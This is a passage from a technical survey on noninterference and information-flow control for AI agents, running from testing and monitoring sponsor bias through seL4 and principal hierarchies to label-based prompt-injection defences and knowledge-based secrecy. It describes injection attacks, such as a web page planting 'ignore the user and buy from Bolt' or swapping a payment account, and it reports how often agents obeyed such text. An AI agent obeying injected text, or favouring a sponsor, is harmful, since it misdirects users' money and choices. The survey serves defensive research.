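*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves that such an outsider cannot refute equality with certainty from any finite number of runs if the two distributions have the same support, meaning that the same outputs are possible under both. Any finite list of answers then has positive probability even if the distributions are equal, so an observed difference could still be a coincidence, as it could in the experiments of Tschantz and colleagues.

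Testers can accept a small error rate. To tell equal distributions from ones that differ by at least ε, they need a number of runs for each sponsor proportional to 1/ε². With two possible answers, ε is the difference in the probability of "Bolt". Finding a gap of 1.5 percentage points thus takes a hundred times as many runs as finding a gap of 15. The number of runs also grows with the variety of possible outputs when the tester does not know the usual output distribution in advance. Comparing which laptop an assistant names takes relatively few runs, but Xu considers it hopeless to test whether anything at all about a free-text response has changed.

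### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Testing leaves a margin of error, so it is natural to ask whether somebody could prove a 2-safety property of a neural network directly. Researchers do this for global robustness, which requires that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. For a network N and a chosen output ℓ,

for all inputs x and x′ in a given region, if no component of x differs from x′ by more than ε, then |N_ℓ(x) − N_ℓ(x′)| ≤ δ.

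This is noninterference with "equal" relaxed to "close". Local robustness, the more common target, fixes x in advance, so only one input is unknown.

A tiny network from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, shows where the difficulty lies. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

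Their standard method for bounding one copy puts the output between 0 and 3. Comparing two such ranges shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 3, even if the inputs are nearly identical. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each of the two sums inside the brackets changes by at most 0.2. Taking the maximum with 0 cannot enlarge a change, so the output changes by at most 0.4.

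Athavale and colleagues track the two executions and their difference together, layer by layer, with sharper bounds than these. Their tool, TwoSafe, checks a version of global robustness for classifiers that takes confidence into account. Under an earlier version of the property, no small change to the input could turn a high-confidence classification into a different one, and they found that even intuitively secure networks could fail it. Their version requires agreement only when both classifications are high-confidence, which makes sense if people check the doubtful cases by hand. Earlier verifiers handled networks of 15 neurons, while TwoSafe handles networks up to 500 neurons wide, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. The test cases included networks for classifying particles at CERN and for recognising human activity from wearable devices.

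Bounds of this kind are safe but may be too loose. In the tiny network, the true maximum change is 0.2, so a verifier relying on the bound of 0.4 would raise a false alarm if δ were 0.3. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by picking a neuron and considering separately the pairs of executions in which its value rises and those in which it falls. The paper's tool, SABRE, solved more problems than competing methods, and did so faster, on a set of 817 drawn from aircraft collision avoidance and the recognition of digits, objects and traffic signs. SABRE can still fail to prove a property that is true.

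These verifiers are far from handling a large language model. TwoSafe is limited to networks with hundreds of neurons, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The verifiers also assume simple feed-forward networks that produce one output, while a language model generates a long answer piece by piece and feeds each piece back into itself. Changes to its high inputs may not be small, either. A proof of global robustness covers changes of at most ε to a few numbers, so it would not cover replacing "Acme" with "Bolt" in an operator's instructions unless the two names had nearly identical numerical representations.

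### What a monitor can see

One could monitor a system in use if nobody can prove the property in advance, but a single trace can't show whether a 2-safety property holds, because a compliant system and a violating system could both have produced it.

A monitor that keeps earlier traces can do more. It can report a violation of a "for all pairs" formula as soon as it has seen both traces in a bad pair, though it can never confirm compliance while new traces may still arrive. For a "for every execution there exists another" formula, it generally can't confirm either violation or compliance. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) illustrates this with opacity, which requires every execution to look to the public like one that started in a public state. An execution with no match so far may get one later, and even if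 every execution so far has a match, a new one may arrive without one.

Their remedy is to give the monitor a function that constructs every trace a public start could lead to, and possibly some extra ones. If none of these traces matches, the violation is certain. Providing such a function requires knowing a lot about the system beforehand.

Bad pairs may also be rare in ordinary use. Two customers seldom have the same conversation with an assistant under different sponsors, so somebody usually has to run the second conversation on purpose.

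A single trace can still be evidence, and Xu calculates how good that evidence can be. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from a clean system and P₁ the distribution from a violating one. Score a monitor by the average of two rates, the share of clean traces it approves and the share of violating traces it blocks. If A is the set of traces it approves, the score is

½ + ½ (P₀(A) − P₁(A)),

which is at most ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of traces. Suppose a clean assistant recommends Bolt 30% of the time and a biased one 45%, and the monitor sees only the recommendation. Then TV is 0.15, and no monitor can score above 57.5%, however intelligent it is. Blocking every recommendation of Bolt achieves exactly that.

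In September 2026, Xu reported that language models used as monitors fell well short of this limit when they were given one trace, and did far better when they were also given a second execution that had actually been run and an explicit rule for comparing the two.

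## Intransitive noninterference and chains of principals

A shopping assistant has to read web pages, some of which belong to people who want the user's money. A sensible rule is that a web page may affect a payment only through the user's approval. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference can't express this, because it specifies who may affect whom but not by what route.

The notation u ↣ v means that u may affect v. The rule permits page ↣ user and user ↣ payment tool, but forbids page ↣ payment tool. A policy is transitive if u ↣ v and v ↣ w always imply u ↣ w, so a transitive policy that permits the first two flows must also permit the third. Rushby proved that the transitive policies are exactly those that can be expressed by giving every party a clearance level and letting information flow only upwards, so no choice of levels can express the rule.

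Leaving page ↣ payment tool out of the policy and keeping the usual definition doesn't work either. The purge then deletes everything the page did, including the offer that the user read and approved, so a click on "approve" would have to lead to the same payment whether the page asked for 800 or 900. A user who types in the amount avoids this problem, since the amount is then part of the user's own command. Rushby found only one plausible reading of such a policy under the usual definition, in which the intermediary consists of two isolated halves. One half of the user would read pages and the other would approve payments.

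Rushby uses the term "channel control" for policies that prescribe a route for information. The standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Message bodies pass through an encryption unit, while headers go through a bypass because network switches have to read them. The policy allows the unencrypted side to affect the output only through these two components.

### Keeping what a permitted chain carries on

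In 1987, Haigh and Young proposed a better purge, which deletes an action only if no permitted chain of later actions could carry its effect to the observer. Rushby adopted this purge but replaced their proof method, which he considered incorrect.

Suppose an agent reads the page and drafts the payment, and the user's click sends the draft to the payment tool. The permitted steps are page ↣ agent, agent ↣ user and user ↣ tool, and every party may affect itself. To find which events may affect the tool, we go through them from last to first and keep a list of parties that can still reach it. The list starts with only the tool. If the party behind an event may affect anyone on the list, we keep the event and add that party to the list. Otherwise we delete the event.

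| Event, from last to first | List before this event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5. Tool starts processing | tool | keep |
| 4. Page swaps the account number | tool | delete |
| 3. User approves | tool | keep, add user |
| 2. Agent drafts the payment | tool, user | keep, add agent |
| 1. Page shows a price and an account number | tool, user, agent | keep, add page |

The intransitive purge, or ipurge, is therefore the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5. The ordinary purge would keep only 3 and 5, an approval of nothing, and under a transitive policy it would keep all five. In Rushby's notation, with dom(a) for the party that performs action a, the list is the function sources:

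sources(ε, u) = {u}, where ε is the empty sequence;

sources(a·w, u) = sources(w, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) ↣ v for some v in sources(w, u), and sources(w, u) otherwise;

ipurge(a·w, u) = a·ipurge(w, u) if dom(a) is in sources(a·w, u), and ipurge(w, u) otherwise, with ipurge(ε, u) = ε.

Security then has the same form as before:

out(run(w), u) = out(run(ipurge(w, u)), u) for every sequence w and every party u.

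A tool that meets this condition pays the account in the approved draft, just as it would if the page had never swapped the number. A tool that looked up the number again after the approval would violate the condition.

The ipurge function considers only who acted and in what order, so an irrelevant action can complete a chain. Suppose that after the swap the agent posts a delivery estimate and the user clicks "thanks". The page's second action is now followed by an agent action and a user action, so ipurge keeps it, and the policy allows the new account number to affect the payment. To prevent this, a modeller can treat the approval of each payment as a separate party from the user's other actions.

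### An order that no intermediary knew

In 2007, Ron van der Meyden objected that this definition still lets too much through. Suppose two sellers each deal with their own assistant, and both assistants report to one buyer. Seller 1 may affect only assistant 1, seller 2 may affect only assistant 2, and both assistants may affect the buyer. The sellers make offers o₁ and o₂, and then the assistants send reports r₁ and r₂. Compare two sequences:

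o₁ o₂ r₁ r₂ and o₂ o₁ r₁ r₂.

For the buyer, ipurge keeps all four events in both sequences, because a report follows each offer. The purged sequences differ, so the definition allows the buyer's screen to show which seller moved first. But each assistant sees only its own seller's offer, and without a shared clock the two could not work out the order even by pooling everything they know. Van der Meyden shows this in *Applications to Security* for a machine with this structure. If the screen does show the order, the information must have reached the buyer by some other path, such as a counter that numbers incoming offers. Colluding sellers could use that path to bypass both assistants and send the buyer one bit per round by choosing who goes first.

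The principle behind the objection, as van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, puts it, is that whatever a party knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of those who can affect it. His replacement for ipurge, TA-security, builds up the most that each party may know, action by action. Write ta(w, u) for the most that u may know after the sequence w. Nobody knows anything at first, so ta(ε, u) = ε. After a further action a,

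ta(w·a, u) = (ta(w, u), ta(w, dom(a)), a) if dom(a) ↣ u, and ta(w, u) otherwise.

The party u adds to its earlier information the fact that a happened and everything the actor could have known when it acted. A system is TA-secure if, for every party u and all sequences w and w′,

if ta(w, u) = ta(w′, u), then out(run(w), u) = out(run(w′), u).

For the two sellers, the calculation is:

```
after both offers:  assistant 1 has (ε, ε, o₁)
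                    assistant 2 has (ε, ε, o₂)
                    buyer has ε
after r₁:           buyer has B = (ε, (ε, ε, o₁), r₁)
after r₂:           buyer has (B, (ε, ε, o₂), r₂)
```

The result is the same whichever offer came first, so the buyer's screen must be the same too. The buyer may still learn that report r₁ came before r₂, since both went directly to the buyer.

The new definition also explained a gap in Rushby's theory. Rushby had adapted the unwinding proof to intransitive policies and shown that it establishes ipurge-security, but not that every ipurge-secure system has such a proof. Van der Meyden (2015) shows that the same unwinding conditions are sound and complete for TA-security, although completeness requires expanding the machine so that its states record the whole history. Verifiers who used Rushby's method had therefore been proving TA-security, which is stronger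 than ipurge-security.

### Approving something unseen

TA-security allows the tool to receive only information that the user could have known, even if the user did not know it. Suppose the draft shows the price, but the account number sits in a hidden field that the click passes on. The account number set by the page then reaches the payment through the agent and the user, so TA-security permits this flow. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) describes a machine whose intermediary likewise passes on a fact that it never observes.

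Two stricter definitions count only what the intermediary has observed. Under TO-security, an action can pass on only what the actor had seen and done before it. The hidden account number would violate this, so the system would have to show it before the click. ITO-security also lets through what the actor sees as an immediate result of the action, so a confirmation screen that appears on clicking would be enough, even though the user can no longer refuse. TO-security implies ITO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies ipurge-security, and none of the converses holds.

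For approvals, TO-security looks like the right choice, but it is much harder to check. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that an algorithm can check ipurge-security and TA-security of a finite-state system in polynomial time, but that TO-security is undecidable. This means no algorithm can decide it for every such system, though somebody may still find a proof for a particular one.

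Even TO-security covers only what was on the screen, and users may click without reading. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestion too readily) among the weaknesses of agents that ask people for permission. The agent may also have followed instructions on the page and written a misleading summary of the draft. The policy permits every step in that chain. Rushby acknowledged the same limit for the encryption device in a footnote, where he says that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

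These definitions, too, assume a deterministic machine. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) suggests that one can often model the source of randomness as an additional party. The random numbers a model uses would then need their own permitted step to the agent. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang) instead proposes several ways to extend TA-security to nondeterministic machines.

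### A kernel with a proof

The best-known practical use of an intransitive policy is in seL4, a small operating-system kernel that divides a computer into partitions. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that the programs in all partitions are malicious and cooperate, and that the attacker knows all the code in the system but not the contents of other partitions. As Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* explains, the theorem guarantees that the kernel enforces a flow policy derived from the system's current access control policy.

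Murray and colleagues carried out most of their proof on an abstract specification of the kernel. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code refines this specification. Refinement can break some information-flow properties, so they chose a formulation that it preserves, which they estimate saved about nine tenths of the effort. They found no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but they identified features that partitions must not use between themselves. For example, a sender that waits until its message arrives can learn something about the receiver, which lets information flow in the wrong direction.

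The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct. It also excludes fine-grained timing. In one known timing channel, a partition overruns its time slot by making a system call just before the slot ends. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for newer, 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of the year, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that the company Proofcraft completed it.

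For the shopping assistant, such a kernel could run the browser, the language model, the approval screen and the payment program in separate partitions. The browser could reach the payment program only through the approval screen, however badly the model behaved. But the kernel can't separate anything inside the model's partition, where the page's text and the user's instructions enter the same context. Systems that label the data an agent handles try to control that part of the flow.

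### Who acts for whom, and whose instruction wins

AI developers call the parties a model serves its principals and often speak of a principal hierarchy. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov used the same term in the decentralized label model, which they introduced in 1997 in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. In their model, a principal is a user, group or role, and the hierarchy records who may act for whom. A principal that acts for another has all of the other's powers. The relation is transitive, so if a manager acts for a department and the department acts for a company, the manager acts for the company.

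Each piece of data carries a label that lists its owners and the readers each owner permits. Suppose the user permits only the payment tool to read a card number, while the operator (the business that deploys the assistant) permits both the tool and a log. Only the tool may read it, because a reader needs every owner's permission. An owner can relax only its own part of the label.

Neither Anthropic's ranking of principals nor OpenAI's ranking of instructions is an acts-for relation in Myers and Liskov's sense. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, operators and users as principals, and says to trust them in roughly that order. The order is not strict, since users have some protections that operators can't remove. An operator outranks a user but can't waive those protections on the user's behalf. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model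 Spec* ranks instructions as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and a higher level normally prevails in a conflict.

A flow policy can't express such a ranking. Suppose an operator instructs an assistant to recommend only laptops in stock, and a user asks it to include the others. One assistant follows the operator and another follows the user. Both fit a policy with operator ↣ assistant and user ↣ assistant, because each party may affect the answer and the policy doesn't specify who prevails. A formula that comes closer, though it isn't from the literature, is

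answer(o, m) = answer(o, m′) for all user messages m and m′ that differ only on a point settled by the operator's instruction o.

This is noninterference restricted to conflicts. It rejects an assistant that follows the user but, like other rules against influence, accepts one that ignores both principals.

Both documents also distinguish information from instructions. By default, text from a web page or a tool may inform the model but has no authority to direct it. A flow policy represents "this laptop is out of stock" and "ignore the user and buy from Bolt" as the same step, page ↣ agent, so it must either permit both or forbid both.

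Developers therefore train models to observe the difference, with mixed results. Syed and colleagues report a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases in which outside text contained planted instructions. An agent built on GPT-4 followed them in about a quarter of cases, and more often when the attacker reinforced the wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure doesn't show how often current models fail. But any rate above zero violates a guarantee of the kind seL4 gives, and attackers can choose the cases in which the model fails. Even if training makes violations rare, this is a good reason to enforce the payment rule outside the model.

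Permissions may also change over time. For example, a user might let the agent pay up to 50 euros without asking, then withdraw that permission a week later. Eggert and van der Meyden found that when policies change, the flows a policy permits are not always the same as those it doesn't prohibit. They define two versions of security, one that gives priority to permissions and one that gives priority to prohibitions. The two agree exactly when the policy meets a condition on what each party knows about the policy's current state, so they may disagree if the agent doesn't know whether its permission still stands.

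### Who controls a release

Approval can also release information. Suppose the user tells the assistant to send a shop whatever it needs for a delivery. The user owns the data and has agreed to its release, which satisfies the label model's requirement that the owner authorize it. But the content of the shop's page determines which data the assistant sends.

Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, forbids this. If the page can't tell two users apart by one request, it must not be able to do so by any other. Take two users who share the postcode 1010, but only one of whom has a health note in the assistant's memory:

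| What the page asks for | User with a health note | User without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode | sends 1010 | sends 1010 |
| Postcode and health note | sends 1010 and the note | sends 1010 only |

Only the second request distinguishes the two users, so the page controls what the assistant releases, and the assistant fails. It would pass if the user had chosen the fields beforehand on a form the page couldn't alter, because the assistant would then release only the postcode in response to either request.

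The condition doesn't limit how much the system releases. An assistant that sends every shop the health note, whatever the page asks for, is robust, because no attack makes it release more than it already does.

The condition is too strict in another respect. Suppose a page explains that the courier needs a phone number, and the user reads this and agrees to send it. Robustness forbids this release because the page caused it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later defined a weaker version, qualified robustness, that lets untrusted data influence a release after an explicit endorsement. Here the endorsement is the user's decision to accept the page's request, so the protection again depends on whether the user understood what they were approving.

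## Noninterference guarantees for language-model agents

A kernel like seL4 cannot control what happens inside the language model, where text from a web page may act as an instruction and steer the agent. This is prompt injection, and researchers have proved noninterference theorems about agents exposed to it. The high input is the untrusted text, and the low outputs are the agent's tool calls. The theorems limit how much a change in the text can change the calls.

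The defences behind these theorems don't try to recognise malicious text. They keep track of where each piece of data came from.

### Labels that follow the data

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built such a defence into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that they first described in February 2026. Every value in LLMbda carries a label. In the simplest version, a label is a set of up to two tags, "untrusted" and "secret", and both tags mark data as high. Labels combine by union (the general term is a join). In simplified form:

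label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

label(conversation after message m) = label(conversation) ∪ label(m)

label(model's answer) = label(conversation)

Each tool accepts a set A of tags, and a call goes ahead only if label(arguments) ⊆ A. A payment tool might accept "secret", since it needs the user's card number, but not "untrusted". (Some other systems rank labels by trust and refuse a call whose label is too low, which amounts to the same check.)

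Suppose a user asks an agent to read a shop's page and then pay for a laptop. The conversation starts with an empty label. Once the page is added to the conversation, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every later answer from the agent. The request to pay is one of those answers, so the tool rejects it. The tool would reject it even if the page were harmless, because nobody can tell which parts of a conversation shaped a given answer.

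Branches can leak secrets through the implicit flows that Sabelfeld and Myers described. Garby and colleagues found such a flow in CaMeL, a leading defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It arises because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. LLMbda avoids the same problem with conversations by stopping any program that, inside a branch that depends on a secret, tries to add a message to a conversation that isn't tagged secret. Adding the tag at that point instead would leave the same gap, because runs that skip the branch would leave the conversation untagged.

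### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent with a single conversation therefore can't pay for anything once it has read a web page. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. A reading model answers questions about untrusted data, but can't call tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that this keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

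For the request "buy this laptop if it costs less than 900 euros", the planner might write:

```
page  := fetch(shop_address)
price := reader("What does the laptop cost?", page)
if price < 900 then pay(shop_account, price)
```

The planner writes all three lines before the agent fetches the page, so nothing on the page can add a fourth. But the price comes from the page, so it is untrusted, and so is everything inside the branch, because the price determines whether the branch runs. A payment tool that rejects untrusted data therefore blocks the call, even though the user asked for it. If the user had asked the agent to pay a fixed amount to a known account and to summarise the page, both steps would have run.

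CaMeL has a planner of this kind, which writes code. Its labels are richer than two tags because each value carries a record of its sources and permitted recipients (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). FIDES, built at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the more common loop in which the planner chooses one call at a time. But if a tool's result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it needs information from the contents, it can query the reading model, which must answer in a fixed format.

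Costa and colleagues also define the tasks for which the planner never needs to look. Write S(d) for the sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve a task when the outside data are d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all possible d,

which means that one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Forwarding a named file to a colleague is data-independent. Carrying out "the tasks due today" on a to-do list isn't, and on tasks like that protection and usefulness conflict.

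The three systems differ most in what their designers have proved. Garby and colleagues, who are comparing their own system with its rivals, describe the differences as follows:

| System | Agents covered | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | Code written by the planner | No comparable theorem, and its designers call formalisation a crucial next step |
| FIDES | One fixed loop, with any tools | Noninterference for that loop, but its secrecy guarantee ignores flows through control decisions and assumes a deterministic model |
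| LLMbda | Any program in the language, including code the model writes | Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference |

### The theorem

Because language models sample their answers, the LLMbda theorem compares probabilities. Take an observer m who sees only some labels, for example only trusted values. Let a and b be two starting states that look the same to m, such as one agent facing two versions of a web page. Write D_a(q) for the probability that a run from a finishes with outcome q, where outcomes that m can't tell apart count as one. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and label checks stop others. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference at m, or TIPNI(m), requires that

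for all such a and b, some ω with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1 satisfies D_a(q) ≤ ω(q) and D_b(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

In words, letting more runs finish could by itself make the two distributions equal. Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program without marked exceptions satisfies TIPNI(m) for every m.

As an example, suppose an agent orders a laptop with these probabilities:

| Outcome | First version of the page | Second version | Larger of the two |
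| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders Acme | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Orders Bolt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so they can serve as ω and the condition holds. If the second version led to Bolt with probability 0.6 and every run finished, the larger values would add up to 1.1, and the agent would violate the condition. When every run finishes under both versions, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, half the sum of the absolute differences between them can be at most the average probability of getting no result. In the table both figures are 0.15, so the page has as much influence as the theorem allows. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an agent whose runs often hang or fail a check. It also doesn't limit what an outside program could learn by running the agent repeatedly.

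To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues construct ω using a second way of running the program, which skips a computation as soon as its label goes beyond what m may see and substitutes a dummy value. Skipping can only help a run to finish, so every outcome is at least as probable as before. The second way never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same distribution, ω, from both a and b.

The proof works for any model and any answers, including answers that contain code. LLMbda runs such code with the label of the conversation that produced it.

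### Endorsement, and what Lean has checked

To allow tasks like the laptop purchase, LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that removes the untrusted tag from a value. It can't remove the secret tag, and it has no effect inside a branch that depends on untrusted data.

For programs that use this command, Garby and colleagues prove an "insulated" version of the theorem:

TIPNI(m) holds for every observer m who can see untrusted data as well as trusted data.

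Such an observer can see all data except secrets. The insulated theorem therefore protects secrets no matter what untrusted text the agent reads or what it endorses. The theorem doesn't protect integrity, because if a plan endorses an account number from a web page, the page determines where the money goes.

Garby and colleagues suggest two ways to limit endorsement. The first refuses values that have already been endorsed, and the second accepts only values from a fixed list of n, so an attacker could choose at most log₂ n bits. They have not proved what either achieves. Neither helps much with payments, because the first doesn't restrict which account number gets through and the second needs a short list, which account numbers don't come from.

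The proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, has checked both theorems and a third about the interpreter, the program that runs the agent and calls the model. The third theorem shows that the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability given by the language's definition. As far as Garby and colleagues know, no earlier agent software had machine-checked security theorems about the program that actually runs. The third theorem assumes that the model's answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each conversation. The theory also treats every tool and data source as part of the program, but a real bank, for example, is outside it. No proof can show whether a developer put the right label on each source and the right check on each tool.

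### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Randori's planner first practises on made-up data, so that it can correct its code without seeing real untrusted text, and then writes the final plan. They ran each of the 16 banking tasks with each of nine attacks, three times on each of three models, and two of the 1,296 attacked runs ended in a successful attack.

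Both successful attacks involved GPT-5.2 and the same pair. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, the planner had endorsed the file's contents, and an attacker had replaced them. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but also can't complete the task when the file is genuine.

The labels explain only part of the success in the other 1,294 runs. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the planner from the reader is generally enough to stop it. Labels could matter in the remaining 47 pairs, but CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 attacks on those pairs even with its label checks switched off. The benchmark's attacks are therefore a poor test of what labels add, and the case for labels rests mainly on the theorems.

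The share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it was:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randori | 75% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not reported | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and almost twice as well as CaMeL with them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of how each system tracks labels, because Randori's tools have less strict policies than CaMeL's and some of its advantage comes from endorsement, which gives up the integrity guarantee. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are also wide, at 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

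### What enforcement costs

Other systems lose about as much as CaMeL does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the model write its programs in Haskell, whose type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without an information-flow policy and 8 with one.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that reuse results from earlier requests. The planner writes one complete plan per request, in a language with only six kinds of step, and SPA checks every flow in the plan before it runs any tool. If a plan fails this check, SPA abandons the request, because a planner that could keep revising might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. SPA stores results with their labels, and later planners see only a description of each result. With flow control on, the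 attack success rate was 0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. Flow control also made SPA less useful when there were no attacks. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 29.0% of tasks with flow control and 53.0% without it. On the linked-request version, the figures were 35.3% and 62.5%.

In all three systems, the checks prevent the agent from completing between 44% and 47% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tasks and policies differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But Girrens and Wang's explanation for SPA probably applies to the other two systems, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data, which integrity checks are meant to stop.

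Hiding data from the planner recovers some of the loss. With its checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) look for ways an agent can continue after a call is refused. They prove that reading more data never helps a call that was refused for lack of trust, because labels only become more restrictive. APPA therefore searches a set of approved remedies. A person or a fixed rule can authorize one exact call, or a registered program can produce a cleaned copy of the data. The agent can also read risky data in a temporary branch of the conversation. APPA then discards the branch, keeping only an answer from a fixed set, and the main conversation keeps its old label.

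In tests on a public set of agent threats and on office workflows, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. SPA was tested on different tasks, so the results don't show that APPA loses less utility. Kravchenko and colleagues say their guarantee is weaker than general noninterference. It ensures that every exception is authorized and recorded, but an attacker can still choose a false answer from the fixed set.

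One can also change the requirement. In Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the example is an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. It violates noninterference, because anyone who writes to it learns about the calendar, yet this is what the user wants. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The condition is roughly:

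if some outside text lets an attacker tell secret s from secret s′ through the agent, then some outside text also does so through the reference agent.

Like robust declassification, this condition compares four executions, but it needs no list of permitted releases because the task defines what may be released. Dongol proves that an agent meets the condition if, when it first reads untrusted data, it permanently loses every tool that injected text could call. The proof covers injections that each trigger a single call. Like other rules against influence, the condition accepts useless systems, such as an agent with all its tools disabled.

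### What the model may still do

The LLMbda theorems treat the language model as an arbitrary source of answers. This is a strength against prompt injection. Garby and colleagues point out that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model can do only what the tools' checks allow. But a theorem that holds for every possible model can't show that a particular one has good aims. A planner that favours Bolt because of its training can write a plan that buys the wrong laptop using only trusted data, and every label in that plan will be clean. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures that don't arise from information flow.

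The guarantees also don't limit the influence of trusted inputs. FIDES treats the user's messages and the developer's instructions as trusted, so if the developer's instructions name Bolt as the sponsor, FIDES allows the sponsor to influence every tool call. A developer could tag the sponsor's name as untrusted, and LLMbda would then keep it from affecting trusted outputs, but a developer who takes the sponsor's money has little reason to do so.

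The integrity guarantees also do not cover outputs tagged as untrusted. If an assistant bases its advice on web reviews, the advice is untrusted, and the reviewers can influence it without violating any guarantee.

Finally, someone has to decide what each tool may accept. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right permissions change with every request. For example, an agent needs write access to one comment box when asked to comment on a software issue, but not when asked to summarise it. If a language model decides these permissions, or writes the endorsements as in Randori, the security of the whole system depends on that model's judgement.

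## Secrecy defined by what an agent can know

A web page can't steer a planner that never sees it. The dual-LLM pattern relies on this, and the same idea, that an agent can't use what it can't know, leads to a general definition of secrecy. Halpern and O'Neill made this idea precise in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, using a definition of knowledge from distributed computing.

### Knowledge and secrecy

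An agent in the model may be a person, a program or a company. At each moment it has a local state, which contains all the information it can access. A run is one execution, described by every agent's local state at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, m) is time m in run r, and r_i(m) is agent i's local state at that point.

An agent can't tell two points apart if its local state is the same at both. The points that agent i considers possible at (r, m) are therefore

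K_i(r, m) = {(r′, m′) : r′_i(m′) = r_i(m)}.

Agent i knows a fact at (r, m) if the fact is true at every point in K_i(r, m). Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, even facts it could never work out.

Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if

K_i(r, m) ∩ K_j(r′, m′) ≠ ∅ for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′).

In words, every local state of i occurs with every local state of j at some point, so i can never rule out any local state of j. Halpern and O'Neill prove that this holds exactly when i never knows a fact that depends only on j's local state, unless that fact is true at every point.

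Three runs are enough for an example. A customer without a clock sees only the name of the recommended laptop, and Bolt's local state records whether it has paid yet.

| Run | Customer's screen | Has Bolt paid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Acme throughout | Not at first, later yes |
| 2 | Bolt throughout | No |
| 3 | Bolt throughout | Yes |

A customer who sees "Acme" could be at the start of run 1 or later in it, so Bolt may or may not have paid. A customer who sees "Bolt" could be in run 2 or run 3, so again Bolt may or may not have paid, and total secrecy holds. If we remove run 2, "Bolt" appears only when Bolt has paid, so a customer who sees it knows that Bolt has paid. Removing behaviours can therefore break secrecy, as it can break generalized noninterference, but it doesn't always. If we remove run 1 instead, nobody sees "Acme", and seeing "Bolt" still doesn't reveal whether Bolt has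 paid.

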